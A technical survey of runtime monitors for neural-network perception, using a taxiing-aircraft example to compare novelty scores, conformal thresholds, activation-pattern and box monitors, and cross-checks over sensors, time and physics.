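The network's confidence is its largest softmax probability, and the score is 1 minus this confidence. An unfamiliar image should fit no class well, so its score should be high. The *energy* score, −log Σ exp(zₖ), also depends on the overall size of the logits. With two classes, images with logits (10, 2) and (1, −7) both get a confidence of 99.97%, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. Their energies are about −10 and −1, so only the energy score marks the second image as less familiar.

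The taxiing network outputs a position in metres, so neither of these scores applies unless engineers redesign it to choose between position zones. Feature-based scores avoid this problem. They use the vector e(x) of activations in the network's last layer before the output. The *Mahalanobis* score is

s(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average feature vector of class c and Σ is here the covariance matrix, which describes how the features normally vary. A network without classes can use a single average. The formula measures each deviation relative to normal variation. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first and only 0.25 in the second.

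The *nearest-neighbour* score is the average distance from e(x) to the k closest training examples. Suppose the training images come from early morning and noon. Their average may lie in the gap between the two groups, so a mid-morning image could appear highly familiar under a Mahalanobis score with a single average. Its nearest-neighbour score would be high, indicating that the image is unusual. However, the monitor must store and search the training data to compute this score.

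An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image x into a few numbers and rebuilds it as x̂. Its *reconstruction error*, ‖x − x̂‖², should be higher for images unlike the training data, but a blank grey image of fog may be easy to rebuild and so have a low error even if the training data contained no fog.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, rejected nearest-neighbour methods because of the storage they require. They used an autoencoder and a second network that maps training images close to a fixed point and scores new images by their distance from it. In their simulated emergency-braking test, a network estimated the distance to an obstacle from camera images, and added rain could cause errors large enough for a collision. The detectors raised few false alarms about novelty and responded in under 1 s, though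 a 1 s delay would use a quarter of the taxiing aircraft's time budget. They took about as long to run as the perception network itself. Vanderbilt University's list of assurance monitors includes a 2021 successor that also indicates which image feature probably caused the alarm, which can help in choosing a fallback.

### What a threshold at 1% promises

A raw score of 37 means little by itself. A *conformal p-value* makes it interpretable by ranking it among the scores s₁, …, sₙ of n held-out calibration images. With high scores meaning unfamiliar, the formula given by Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, becomes

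u(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1).

The monitor raises an alarm when u(x) is at most 0.01. With 999 calibration images, this happens when no more than nine of them score at least as high as the new one. The smallest possible p-value with n calibration images is 1/(n + 1), so the monitor can never raise an alarm with fewer than 99.

The method works with any score. If the new image and the calibration images are drawn independently from the same distribution, the new image's score is equally likely to take any rank, so the probability of an alarm is at most 1%. Such an alarm is false if the monitor is meant to detect novelty. The guarantee has several limits.

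The guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, and engineers have only one. With 999 calibration images and a continuous score, the actual rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets, and it exceeds 1% for nearly half of them. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values. For a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, the guarantee then holds at every threshold, but the monitor sometimes detects fewer outliers.

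The guarantee also applies to single frames rather than to whole runs. A five-minute run has 3,000 frames, so a 1% false alarm rate means 30 false alarms on average, or one every 10 s. An average of one false alarm in 100 runs would require a threshold of 1 in 300,000, and therefore at least 299,999 calibration images. At 10 frames a second, that is more than eight hours of video, and consecutive frames are far from independent.

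Tests that combine p-values across a stream of frames also need to account for the dependence between them. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the p-values are dependent because they all use the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues calculated the effect on Fisher's test, a standard way of combining p-values. With three times as many test images as calibration images, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5% in large samples.

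The threshold provides no guarantee about the miss rate because it is calculated using only familiar images. If engineers replaced s(x) with a random number unrelated to the image, the false-alarm guarantee would still hold, but the monitor would miss about 99% of novel frames. Engineers need novel images to estimate the miss rate, and the estimate applies only to the kinds of novelty they collected.

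A p-value of 0.01 also does not mean that the image is 99% likely to be novel. Suppose 100 of 100,000 frames are novel, and the monitor detects 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only 8% of its alarms are correct. Cai and Koutsoukos note that a low p-value can also come from a rare image from the training distribution.

### Novel inputs and wrong outputs

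The controller proof depends on the position error, not on whether the input is familiar. Guérin and colleagues tested how well novelty detection catches errors by simulating a perfect novelty detector, which was possible because they knew which images came from the familiar test set and which from elsewhere. They used 27 sets of novel images and two network architectures, and counted how many of the networks' errors the detector would catch.

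When the novel images showed unknown classes, a perfect detector of novel images caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The errors it missed were on familiar images. Results were worse for images with changed brightness, blur or pixelation, and for images deliberately altered to cause errors. In these cases, the detector also rejected many images that the network classified correctly.

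Even the 93% is too favorable, because it depends on the proportion of novel images in the test. Suppose a network is right on 94% of familiar images and wrong on all novel ones. In a test with 10,000 of each, a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 1% of images in service are novel, the same detector catches about 14%, because most errors then occur on familiar images.

The monitor that best detects novel inputs may not be the best at detecting the network's errors. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that they ranked differently on the two tasks. The monitor that draws boxes around the network's activations caught the most errors but not the most novel images. Dario and colleagues, who study monitors for runway detection, conclude from this work that novelty is at best a rough proxy for error.

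### What cannot be learned from familiar data

There are theoretical limits to what any score can achieve. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied learners trained only on familiar examples. They call detection learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the learner's expected error approaches the lowest achievable with the available decision rules. This must hold for every combination of familiar and novel distributions under consideration. They prove that detection is not learnable if every combination is allowed.

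The difficulty is clearest when the two distributions overlap, for example when familiar dry asphalt and novel wet asphalt produce the same camera images. Accepting these images causes the fewest errors if wet asphalt is rare, but rejecting them is better if it is common. A learning algorithm given only dry images has no information about how common wet asphalt will be, so it must choose the same rule in both cases.

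Benchmarks often report the AUROC, the probability that a random novel image scores higher than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC does not depend on how common novel images are, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove impossibility results for it too in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

Detection can be impossible even when the distributions of familiar and novel images do not overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, even for a learner that can use any decision rule. Any finite set of training images leaves gaps, and an image in a gap could be novel or just a familiar kind missing from the sample.

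Garov and Chaudhuri also give conditions under which detection is learnable. One is that every novel input lies more than some known distance D from every familiar one. The monitor can then accept an image only if it is within D of a training example, a rule that uses the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. It never misses a novel image, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. Detection is also learnable if the familiar and novel distributions do not overlap and at least one of them has a smooth enough density.

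These results make detecting clearly different images plausible, and Fang and colleagues reach the same conclusion for images with different content and style. But detection can require an enormous amount of data. If familiar inputs fill a cube ten times as wide as D along each of 20 features, covering it completely takes more than 10²⁰ examples. Familiar images also cannot confirm the distance condition, which is an assumption about the world. An invisible film of water violates it, because the distance between the wet and dry images is zero.

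### What a classifier's scores measure

Practical detectors that rely on a network trained for another task have a further weakness. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that feature-based scores measure whether the network's features are unusual, and that softmax and energy scores measure how clearly the network assigns a known class, but that none of these scores measures whether the image came from a different distribution.

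In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. Its training had not required it to separate cats from dogs, so it produced almost the same features for both. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. This is *near* novelty, meaning that the new images resemble the training images. Showing dogs to a network trained on digits would be *far* novelty, which is usually easier to detect.

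Softmax and energy scores fail in two ways. Many photos in ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes, show objects from several classes. The networks were uncertain about these familiar photos, and the scores separated them from novel photos with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores also could not distinguish images of striped textures from familiar photos.

Li, Lu and colleagues tested softmax, energy and similar scores on 14 networks trained on ImageNet. With thresholds set so that 95% of familiar images passed, the scores missed more than 60% of novel images on average. A monitor with these thresholds would also raise a false alarm on one familiar frame in 20.

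They also tested several common remedies:

- **Larger models:** A large model pretrained on internet-scale data did better. For near novelty, however, its features still left an error of more than 5% that no feature-based score could remove.
- **Training with novel examples:** Teaching the network to be uncertain on a set of unrelated images improved most novelty results, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects under changed conditions.
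- **An extra "unknown" class:** A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as "unknown" recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice. Its known classes were keyboards and porcupines.
- **Modelling the familiar data:** A model that estimates how likely each image is under the familiar distribution seems to address the right question, but models that fitted the familiar data better often detected novelty less well.

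A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows why the last remedy can fail. Familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and novel values follow one with mean 2. Both have standard deviation 1. A monitor based on likelihood raises an alarm at a value of −3 because it is very unlikely under the familiar distribution, even though it is about 3,000 times less likely under the novel one. The right decision depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, and familiar data provide only one of them.

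Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, can give a monitor outside knowledge. The monitor can use such a model to score how closely a camera image matches descriptions such as "a dry taxiway" and "a taxiway covered in snow". The model may have learned features of snow that the taxiing network never needed. The descriptions still have to include the hazard or something similar, and running a large model takes time. If one check took 1.5 s, 15 of the aircraft's 40 frames would pass before it finished.

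An object detection network draws a box around each object it finds, and a monitor can compute a score for every box. If the network overlooks an unfamiliar obstacle, there is no box to score. The monitor therefore also needs a score for the whole image or for regions without boxes, though a small obstacle may hardly affect that score.

### The case for a precautionary alarm

Despite these objections, novelty is the right thing to detect when checking one assumption in the taxiing proof, that frames in service statistically resemble the test frames. On a snow-covered taxiway, the network may still estimate the position correctly, but the tests behind the 1 m error bound give no reason to expect it. An alarm there correctly reports a violation of the sampling assumption, even if the network makes no error.

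Engineers also cannot collect examples of every failure. Hodge and colleagues note that some data are too expensive or dangerous to gather, and that wear can change a sensor's output, such as when its mounting degrades and vibrates more. A novelty score can rise in response to such changes even if nobody listed them. It could reveal some violations of the unwritten assumption that the camera is mounted as it was during data collection.

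Guérin and colleagues' results partly support this view. A classifier cannot correctly label an object of an unknown class, so rejecting the image is always right. The argument for rejection is weaker when the light or weather changes, because the network may still work well.

The usefulness of a precautionary alarm depends on how much more often the network fails on novel frames than on familiar ones. In the earlier example with 100,000 frames, suppose the error exceeds 1 m on 30% of the novel frames and 0.1% of the familiar ones, for a total of about 130 errors. If alarms are unrelated to errors within each group, the monitor catches about 28 of them, or 22%. Only 2.6% of its alarms coincide with an error, but this is about 20 times the error rate over all frames.

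An alarm like this is informative but too unreliable to justify an emergency stop each time. Slowing down is less disruptive. At 2.5 m/s, the aircraft drifts sideways at no more than 0.5 m/s and needs at most 0.25 m of sideways margin to stop. Once it has slowed, a 5 m margin gives a delay budget of 95 frames instead of 40, which leaves more time for other checks. But with a false alarm every 10 s on average, the aircraft would rarely taxi at full speed, so even this response needs a stricter threshold or agreement between several frames.

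Engineers can choose that threshold using labelled test images on which they know the network's error. They can then count false alarms and misses according to that error, which is what the controller proof needs. Guérin and colleagues also recommend fitting the monitor without the training images that the network gets wrong, since the monitor would otherwise learn to treat them as normal. In their test with the box-based monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

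## Monitors on neuron activations

Each neuron in a network layer passes a number, its activation, to the next layer. Feature-based novelty scores measure how far these activations lie from those of the training images. Another family of monitors checks whether the activations fall within a set. To build this set, engineers run the trained network on its training images again, record one layer's activations whenever the output is correct, and summarise them. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm when the layer's activations for a new input fall outside the set.

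Most of these monitors watch layers close to the output, where neurons tend to represent high-level features such as a painted line. They need access to the network's internal values but do not change its weights. Dario and colleagues class them as monitors of the model's scope, because activations depend on both the image and how the network processes it. An alarm therefore does not show whether the image or the processing is abnormal.

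### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, keep one bit per neuron. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLU), which replace negative values with zero, so a neuron counts as "on" if its value is above zero and "off" otherwise. For a classifier, the method has three steps:

1. Run every training image through the network. If the network classifies the image correctly, add its on/off pattern to the set for that class.
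2. Enlarge each set with all patterns that differ from a recorded one in at most γ neurons. The number of differing neurons is called the Hamming distance.
3. In operation, look for the new image's pattern in the set for the predicted class, and raise an alarm if it is missing.

The sets can become very large. In a layer of 40 neurons, a single recorded pattern grows to 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 patterns when γ is 2. Cheng and colleagues store each set as a binary decision diagram, a graph in which patterns share their common parts. Looking up a pattern takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. The diagrams are practical only up to about 200 neurons, so for larger layers the monitor covers only the neurons that most influence the class.

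They tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and monitored the 40-neuron layer just before the output. The network misclassified 1.19% of the test images. The last two columns below follow from the published percentages, given MNIST's usual 10,000 test images:

| γ | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms on misclassified images | Errors caught, of 119 | False alarms, of 9,881 correct outputs |
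|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 82 (69%) | 684 (6.9%) |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 44 (37%) | 157 (1.6%) |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 19 (16%) | 41 (0.4%) |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that alarms become more informative as γ grows, but the monitor also misses far more errors, missing 84% of all errors at γ = 2.

Their second test used German traffic signs. The monitor covered only the stop sign and a quarter of the 84 neurons in the last hidden layer. Raising γ from 0 to 3 cut the alarm rate from 32.9% to 4.6%, and the share of alarms that coincided with errors rose from 10% to 55%. These percentages would fit a sample of 240 images, with 8 errors among 79 alarms at γ = 0 and 6 among 11 at γ = 3. If so, raising γ removed most of the false alarms but made the monitor miss two errors it had caught before, and the numbers are too small to generalise from.

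Later versions don't use the diagrams. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in the tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception*, describe monitors that compare bit strings directly and count the positions where they differ. They point out that this count, the Hamming distance, loses its physical meaning when the monitor uses several bits per neuron.

### Boxes around clusters

An on/off pattern ignores how strongly a neuron responds. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, keep the values and record their range:

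1. For each class, collect the activation vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Group these vectors into clusters. Keep increasing the number of clusters until the relative improvement in fit falls below a threshold τ.
3. Enclose each cluster in the smallest box that contains it, which means storing the minimum and maximum of every neuron.
4. In operation, raise an alarm if the new vector lies in none of the boxes for the predicted class.

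A small example shows why clustering matters. Suppose the monitored layer of the taxiing network has only two neurons, and six correctly read training frames give these activations:

- Morning frames: (1, 7), (2, 8) and (2, 9)
- Afternoon frames: (7, 2), (8, 1) and (9, 2)

The taxiing network has no classes, so all six frames belong to one group. A single box around them allows values from 1 to 9 for both neurons. A new frame with activations (5, 5) is in the middle of this box, so the monitor accepts it, although no training frame had similar activations. With two clusters, each has its own box. The morning box covers 1 to 2 for the first neuron and 7 to 9 for the second, while the afternoon box covers 7 to 9 for the first and 1 to 2 for the second. The point (5, 5) is in neither box, so the monitor raises an alarm.

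An on/off monitor with its threshold at zero would accept (5, 5), because both neurons are on in every frame. If the threshold is each neuron's average, about 4.8, the morning pattern is off–on, the afternoon pattern is on–off, and (5, 5) gives the new pattern on–on. Setting γ to 1 then adds both missing patterns, so the monitor can never raise an alarm.

Boxes need only two stored numbers per neuron and cluster, and checking a box takes time proportional to the number of neurons. On MNIST, Henzinger and colleagues' box monitor covered four layers and processed 10,000 images in 2 s, compared with 17 s for an on/off monitor on one layer. They could not build the on/off monitor for an 84-neuron layer because it ran out of memory at 8 GB. They also tried octagons, which add constraints on pairs of neurons to fit the data more tightly. Octagons on one layer took 121 s, yet they detected fewer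 novel images and raised more false alarms than boxes on four layers.

### Enlarging the boxes

A tight box rejects any activation even slightly beyond the training range. The usual remedy is to stretch each box about its centre. Suppose the taxiing network reads two new frames correctly, with activations (2.1, 8.5) and (2.3, 8), and two wrongly, with activations (2.2, 7.5) and (5, 5). The monitored event is a perception error:

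| Box widths multiplied by | False alarms, of 2 correct readings | Misses, of 2 wrong readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 |

No factor removes both kinds of mistake, because one of the wrong readings is closer to the morning box than one of the correct readings is.

Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor by training networks on some of a dataset's classes and testing them on all the classes. They used MNIST and datasets of clothing images, small photos and traffic signs. An alarm counted as correct if the network's prediction was wrong, as it must be for an unknown class. For MNIST with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms. They determined this figure from the test images, so it does not guarantee zero false alarms on new ones. For the traffic signs, which had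 fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10% from the start.

Monitoring more layers has the opposite effect to enlarging the boxes. If any single layer can trigger an alarm, adding layers can only increase the number of alarms. In the MNIST test, most of the additional alarms were correct. The extra layers helped most when the network had been trained on few of the digits, while the last hidden layer was nearly enough on its own when the network had been trained on many.

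### Tolerating small changes

Stretching every box by the same factor does not account for how sensitive each neuron is. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) calculates the enlargement from the network itself. The method lets each pixel of a training image change by at most Δ and passes the resulting ranges through the network layer by layer to obtain bounds on every neuron. It then builds the box around these bounds instead of the original values. If a frame gives the first neuron a value of 2, but small pixel changes could move it to between 1.6 and 2.35, the box extends to at least 2.35.

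The same idea works for on/off patterns. If a neuron could be either on or off within the bounds, the monitor accepts both. The idea also works when several bits per neuron record which interval contains the neuron's value.

Cheng proves that the resulting monitor never raises an alarm for an image within Δ of a training image. This rules out one source of false alarms, but it also means the monitor misses any error caused by a change to a training image smaller than Δ, including a deliberate manipulation.

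Cheng developed the method after testing monitors on a laboratory race track, where a network computed waypoints from camera images. Slight changes in daylight could push the rate of false alarms, meaning alarms raised while the vehicle was inside its ODD, to around 1%. The best ordinary monitor had a rate of 0.62%, and the robust version reduced it to 0.125%. At the taxiing aircraft's 10 frames a second, the robust version would raise a false alarm every 80 s instead of every 16 s.

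The departures from the ODD were darkness, a construction site and ice on the track. The robust monitor detected them about as often as the ordinary one, but Cheng gives no detection rates. He also found that some monitors with no false alarms raised very few alarms overall.

### Recording the network's mistakes

The monitors so far learn only from correct outputs. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, also build boxes around the activations of training images that the network gets wrong. The monitor then has three verdicts:

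- **Accept:** The activations lie in a "correct" box and in no "incorrect" one.
- **Uncertain:** They lie in boxes of both kinds.
- **Reject:** They lie in no "correct" box.

Suppose the taxiing network misread two training frames with activations (1.8, 8.8) and (3, 9.5). The box around them overlaps a corner of the morning box, so a new frame at (1.9, 8.9) gets the verdict "uncertain". Frequent uncertain verdicts mean either that the boxes are too coarse and more clusters are needed, or that the layer does not separate correct readings from wrong ones, in which case smaller boxes will not help much.

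Wu and colleagues also measure how much empty space clustering removes. They divide the single large box into a grid with as many cells along each side as there are data points, and count the cells that the small boxes touch. The six taxiing frames give a 6 × 6 grid, and the two boxes touch 4 of its 36 cells, or 11%. This number helps engineers choose τ without testing every value. At the extreme, clustering gives every training frame its own box of zero size, and the monitor rejects practically everything new.

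Their experiment used an MNIST network with 99.24% test accuracy. They built monitors for each digit on each of the last four layers, with 12 values of τ, and tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 images of clothing. On the last layer, false alarms were rare, but the monitors missed many of the images they should have rejected. The boxes were too coarse in most cases. Correct digits only started to trigger alarms when τ was very small, usually below 0.1, so the boxes could be shrunk to catch more unknown images before false alarms became a problem. However, clothing is very unlike handwritten digits, so high miss rates on this test are a bad sign for subtler changes.

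### From a yes-or-no verdict to a score

A box gives the same verdict for (2.1, 8.5), which is just outside it, and (5, 5), which is far away. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) turns the verdict into a score. One version counts the neurons outside their range for the best-fitting box, and another adds up how far they fall outside it. The point (2.1, 8.5) has a count of 1 and a distance of 0.1, and (5, 5) has a count of 2 and a distance of 5. Engineers can then use held-out images to set a threshold, as they do for other novelty scores.

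The method also extends boxes to convolutional layers, which apply the same filters across the whole image and produce one grid of activations, called a channel, per filter. Bounding every value would make the monitor react whenever an object moved slightly, so Yahiaoui and colleagues summarise each channel by its smallest value, its largest value and the fraction of positive values. These summaries change little when the painted line moves sideways in the image, but a taxiing network has to estimate the line's sideways position. The summaries could therefore help to detect a strange scene, but they are unlikely to reveal that the network's estimated offset is wrong.

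Yahiaoui and colleagues tested the score on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, photo datasets with 10 and 100 classes. The table shows the AUROC for novelty:

| Layers monitored | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer before the output | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| The same and two convolutional layers | 0.945 | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.775 |
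| The same and four convolutional layers | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.762 |

Earlier layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which helps detect images of a very different kind. They make detection of near novelty on CIFAR-100 worse, because similar photos have the same edges and textures. The AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so these figures do not give a false-alarm rate for a monitor in service. The test also did not measure whether the network's outputs were wrong.

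A single outlier can also stretch a box. If one smeared training frame gives the first neuron a value of 6, and clustering does not separate it from the other morning frames, the morning box's upper limit for that neuron rises from 2 to 6. *RangeAD* (2026) avoids this by placing the borders at quantiles of each neuron's activations, 1% or 0.1% for images, instead of at the extremes. However, familiar images then regularly fall outside some borders. If each of 100 independent neurons left its interval on 1% of familiar images, 63% of those images would have at least one neuron outside its interval. A monitor with such borders therefore needs to count the neurons outside their intervals and tolerate a few.

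Gaussian models, which describe activations by their mean and spread, are also less sensitive to single outliers. Dario and colleagues list hybrid monitors by Hashemi and colleagues that combine Gaussian models with boxes and were designed to detect the network's errors rather than novel inputs.

### Object detectors

A classifier gives one output per image, while an object detector such as YOLO can report many objects or none. He, Wu and Bensalem adapted box monitors to YOLO, and Dario and colleagues used their construction for a runway detector. For each correct detection in the training images, they take the vector of logits, the last values before the final output. They then cluster these vectors and put a box around each cluster. In operation, the monitor checks every detection separately.

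This design cannot catch objects the detector misses, and neither can a novelty score computed for each detected object. *TRIM* (2026) raises the same objection to confidence-based monitors.

A network's inner layers produce activations even when the detector reports nothing, so a monitor can check them for signs of a missed object. *TRIM* does this for detectors that locate objects in three dimensions from laser scans, using statistics of the activations over time. It also cites earlier work on camera-based detectors in which pruning, scaling and on/off coding of activations made missed objects easier to detect. Another approach uses pooled activations to predict the overall quality of the detections in each frame. *TRIM* argues that such a prediction does not directly determine whether the monitor should raise an alarm.

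### What membership in the set proves

An on/off monitor can determine exactly whether an activation vector belongs to the set. An alarm means that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced a pattern within distance γ. Cheng and colleagues argue that this certainty makes such a monitor easier to certify than one with only statistical guarantees. But the check doesn't establish whether the network's output is correct. In their MNIST test with γ = 2, the network correctly classified two-thirds of the images that raised alarms, and 100 of its 119 errors raised no alarm.

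Henzinger and colleagues prove a link between alarms and errors under a strong condition. They call a set *converged* if no further input from a known class would enlarge it. If the set has converged, the predicted class is wrong whenever the monitor raises an alarm. But convergence already implies that every input the network classifies correctly lies inside the set, and no finite dataset can confirm that. To simulate convergence, they added the test images to the boxes and tested on the same images, which guaranteed that there would be no false alarms. Even with a converged set, the network can misclassify an input inside the boxes.

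Boxes can also support a proof about the rest of the network. A verifier proves what the remaining layers can output for any vector inside the box, and the monitor checks on each frame that the actual vector is inside it. Cheng mentions earlier work that used monitored activation ranges this way to verify a highway driving system. Suppose the taxiing network's output is the average of the two activations minus 5. The estimated position then lies between −1 and 0.5 m for any vector in the morning or afternoon box, compared with −4 to 4 m for the single large box, so clustering strengthens the proof as well as the monitor.

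The monitor can detect when this assumption is false without an extra sensor. But the proof bounds only the estimate, while the perception contract bounds the difference between the estimate and the true position. If the aircraft is 4 m from the centreline and the activations still fall in the morning box, the estimate is wrong by at least 3 m and the monitor raises no alarm.

Such a case could plausibly arise if a straight strip of fresh sealant ran beside the worn centreline and the network took it for the line. The activations could then match those produced when the aircraft correctly follows the real line. The on/off pattern would be familiar, the vector would lie well inside a box, and every score would be low. Using smaller boxes or monitoring more layers would not help if the activations matched at every layer, so detecting the error would require information from outside the network,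 such as a second sensor or the aircraft's recorded motion.

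## Cross-checking perception by redundancy, time and physics

Suppose the taxiing aircraft also has a satellite receiver that gives its sideways position to within 1 m. If the camera estimate is also off by at most 1 m, the two readings differ by at most 2 m. A larger difference proves that at least one reading is off by more than 1 m, even though the true position remains unknown. In the sealant example, the network outputs 0 m while the aircraft is 4 m from the centreline. The satellite reading is then at least 3 m, so the difference exceeds 2 m and triggers an alarm.

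As with the jump check, a pass does not confirm the error bound. The satellite reading may be off by 1 m in the same direction as the camera, so only camera errors above 3 m are certain to raise the alarm.

The relation between outputs can also come from earlier frames or from physics. The 2.1 m limit on jumps between frames uses both.

### A second source

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) expresses such relations as short programs called *model assertions*. Each takes the inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score, where 0 means no alarm. One assertion compares a camera with a lidar, a sensor that measures distances by laser. It projects each lidar box onto the camera image and counts the boxes that overlap no camera box. If the lidar finds three vehicles and the camera finds only two of them, the score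 is 1. The example code does not count objects that only the camera finds, so a complete check needs a second loop to count them.

Kang and colleagues inspected 50 random alarms from this kind of check on driving data, and 98% coincided with a real perception error. But the camera model was poor, with a detection score of 10.6 out of 100. It made so many errors that most alarms were likely to coincide with real errors, and a better model would probably give a lower percentage. The 98% figure also doesn't measure how many errors the check missed.

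A second source is not always available. Dario and colleagues point out that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a neural network, and *TRIM* adds that extra sensors just for monitoring are not always worth their cost in production vehicles. *AD²* (2026) compares images that a self-driving car may already have, from cameras with overlapping fields of view and from successive time steps.

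### Objects that vanish, flicker or change class

For checks over time, a developer using Kang and colleagues' library supplies a way to identify each object, a list of attributes that should stay constant (such as its class), and a duration T. The library raises an alarm if an attribute changes, or if an object appears or disappears more than once within T. If T is 1 s, a vehicle that vanishes for 0.3 s and returns triggers an alarm.

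On night-time street video, object detector errors caused 96% of 50 sampled alarms about flickering vehicles and 88% of those about vehicles that appeared too briefly. The rest came from mistakes in matching boxes between frames. Some errors caught on this video had confidences around the 94th percentile of all boxes, so a monitor that flags only low-confidence boxes would have missed them. The driving data had only two frames a second, too few for a flicker check.

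Temporal logics offer a more formal way to write these rules. Ordinary ones describe a fixed number of signals, whereas the number of detected objects varies from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic adds phrases such as "for every object in this frame" and can compare objects across frames. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a tool that monitors such formulas, including an extension for the areas and positions of boxes. One of their formulas, slightly simplified, is

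∀x: (P(x) > 0.8 and x is clear of the image margins) ⇒ previous frame: ∃y: (y = x and P(y) > 0.7),

where P is the detector's confidence. Any object that the detector now reports confidently, well inside the image, must also have been in the previous frame. Suppose the aircraft's camera sees a baggage tractor in the middle of the image:

| Frame | Confidence for the tractor | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
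| 1 | 0.90 | Not evaluated | There is no previous frame |
| 2 | 0.85 | Holds | Frame 1 has the tractor at 0.90 |
| 3 | Not detected | Holds | There is no object to check |
| 4 | 0.88 | Violated | Frame 3 has no tractor |
| 5 | 0.86 | Holds | Frame 4 has the tractor at 0.88 |

The alarm comes only because the tractor reappears. If the detector never found it again, the formula would hold for the rest of the run. It would also hold throughout if the tractor came back at 0.75 in frame 4 and 0.88 in frame 5, because 0.75 is too low to trigger the check in frame 4 but high enough to pass the check that frame 5 triggers. A formula that instead checked from the previous frame to the current one would raise the alarm at frame 3.

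Such formulas are easy to get wrong. Another rule in *PerceMon* is meant to require each object's box to overlap its previous box by at least 30%. As printed, it requires only that the previous frame contain some object y such that, *if* y is x, the boxes overlap. Any object other than x satisfies that condition, so the tractor could jump across the image without raising an alarm as long as the previous frame also showed a parked van. Requiring that y is x *and* that the boxes overlap fixes this, but then every newly appearing object violates the rule.

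With ten objects in view, the tool took about 0.5 ms per frame for each formula, but that time grows exponentially with the number of object variables in the formula. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured the tool's speed but not its false alarms or misses. The more expressive logic in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) can also be computationally expensive to monitor.

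### Size, speed and position

Physical limits can expose an error in a single frame. An assertion by Kang and colleagues raises an alarm when the bounding boxes of three vehicles overlap heavily, because vehicles rarely line up that way. All 50 sampled alarms were correct.

Geometry also gives a size check. For an object standing on level ground, seen by a level camera at height h,

object height = h × (height of the box) / (distance from the horizon down to the bottom of the box),

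with both distances in pixels. If the camera is 2 m above the ground and a box is 90 pixels tall with its bottom edge 60 pixels below the horizon, the object is 3 m tall. A detector that labels it a person has probably got the box or the label wrong. Speed works similarly. If the tractor's estimated position moves 4 m between frames at 10 frames a second, it would have to be travelling at 144 km/h.

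The vehicle's own motion can reveal a frozen camera. If the camera keeps sending the same image, the position estimate stays constant and passes every check for sudden jumps. But if the wheels are turning, the image should be changing. *ActFovea* (2026) applies this idea to robot arms by comparing motion in the images with joint readings and recent commands. When the experimenters replayed frozen images, the monitor triggered a safe stop procedure in every trial.

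### Finding the faulty source

When a camera and a radar disagree, the mismatch alone does not show which is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests optionally breaking the tie with a prediction of the current scene, based on earlier frames and the vehicle's own motion. Known fault rates also help. Suppose a camera is wrong 5% of the time and a radar 0.5%, their faults are independent, and every fault causes a mismatch. The camera is then at fault in about 91% of mismatches. Always discarding the camera reading would therefore discard a correct one in the other 9%.

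With more sources, the pattern of disagreements can show which one is faulty. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) adapted a theory from the 1960s about computers with several processors that test one another. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) extended it in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*. Their *diagnostic graph* connects each possible fault to the tests it can affect. A system is *κ-diagnosable* if the test results always identify every fault when at most κ are present.

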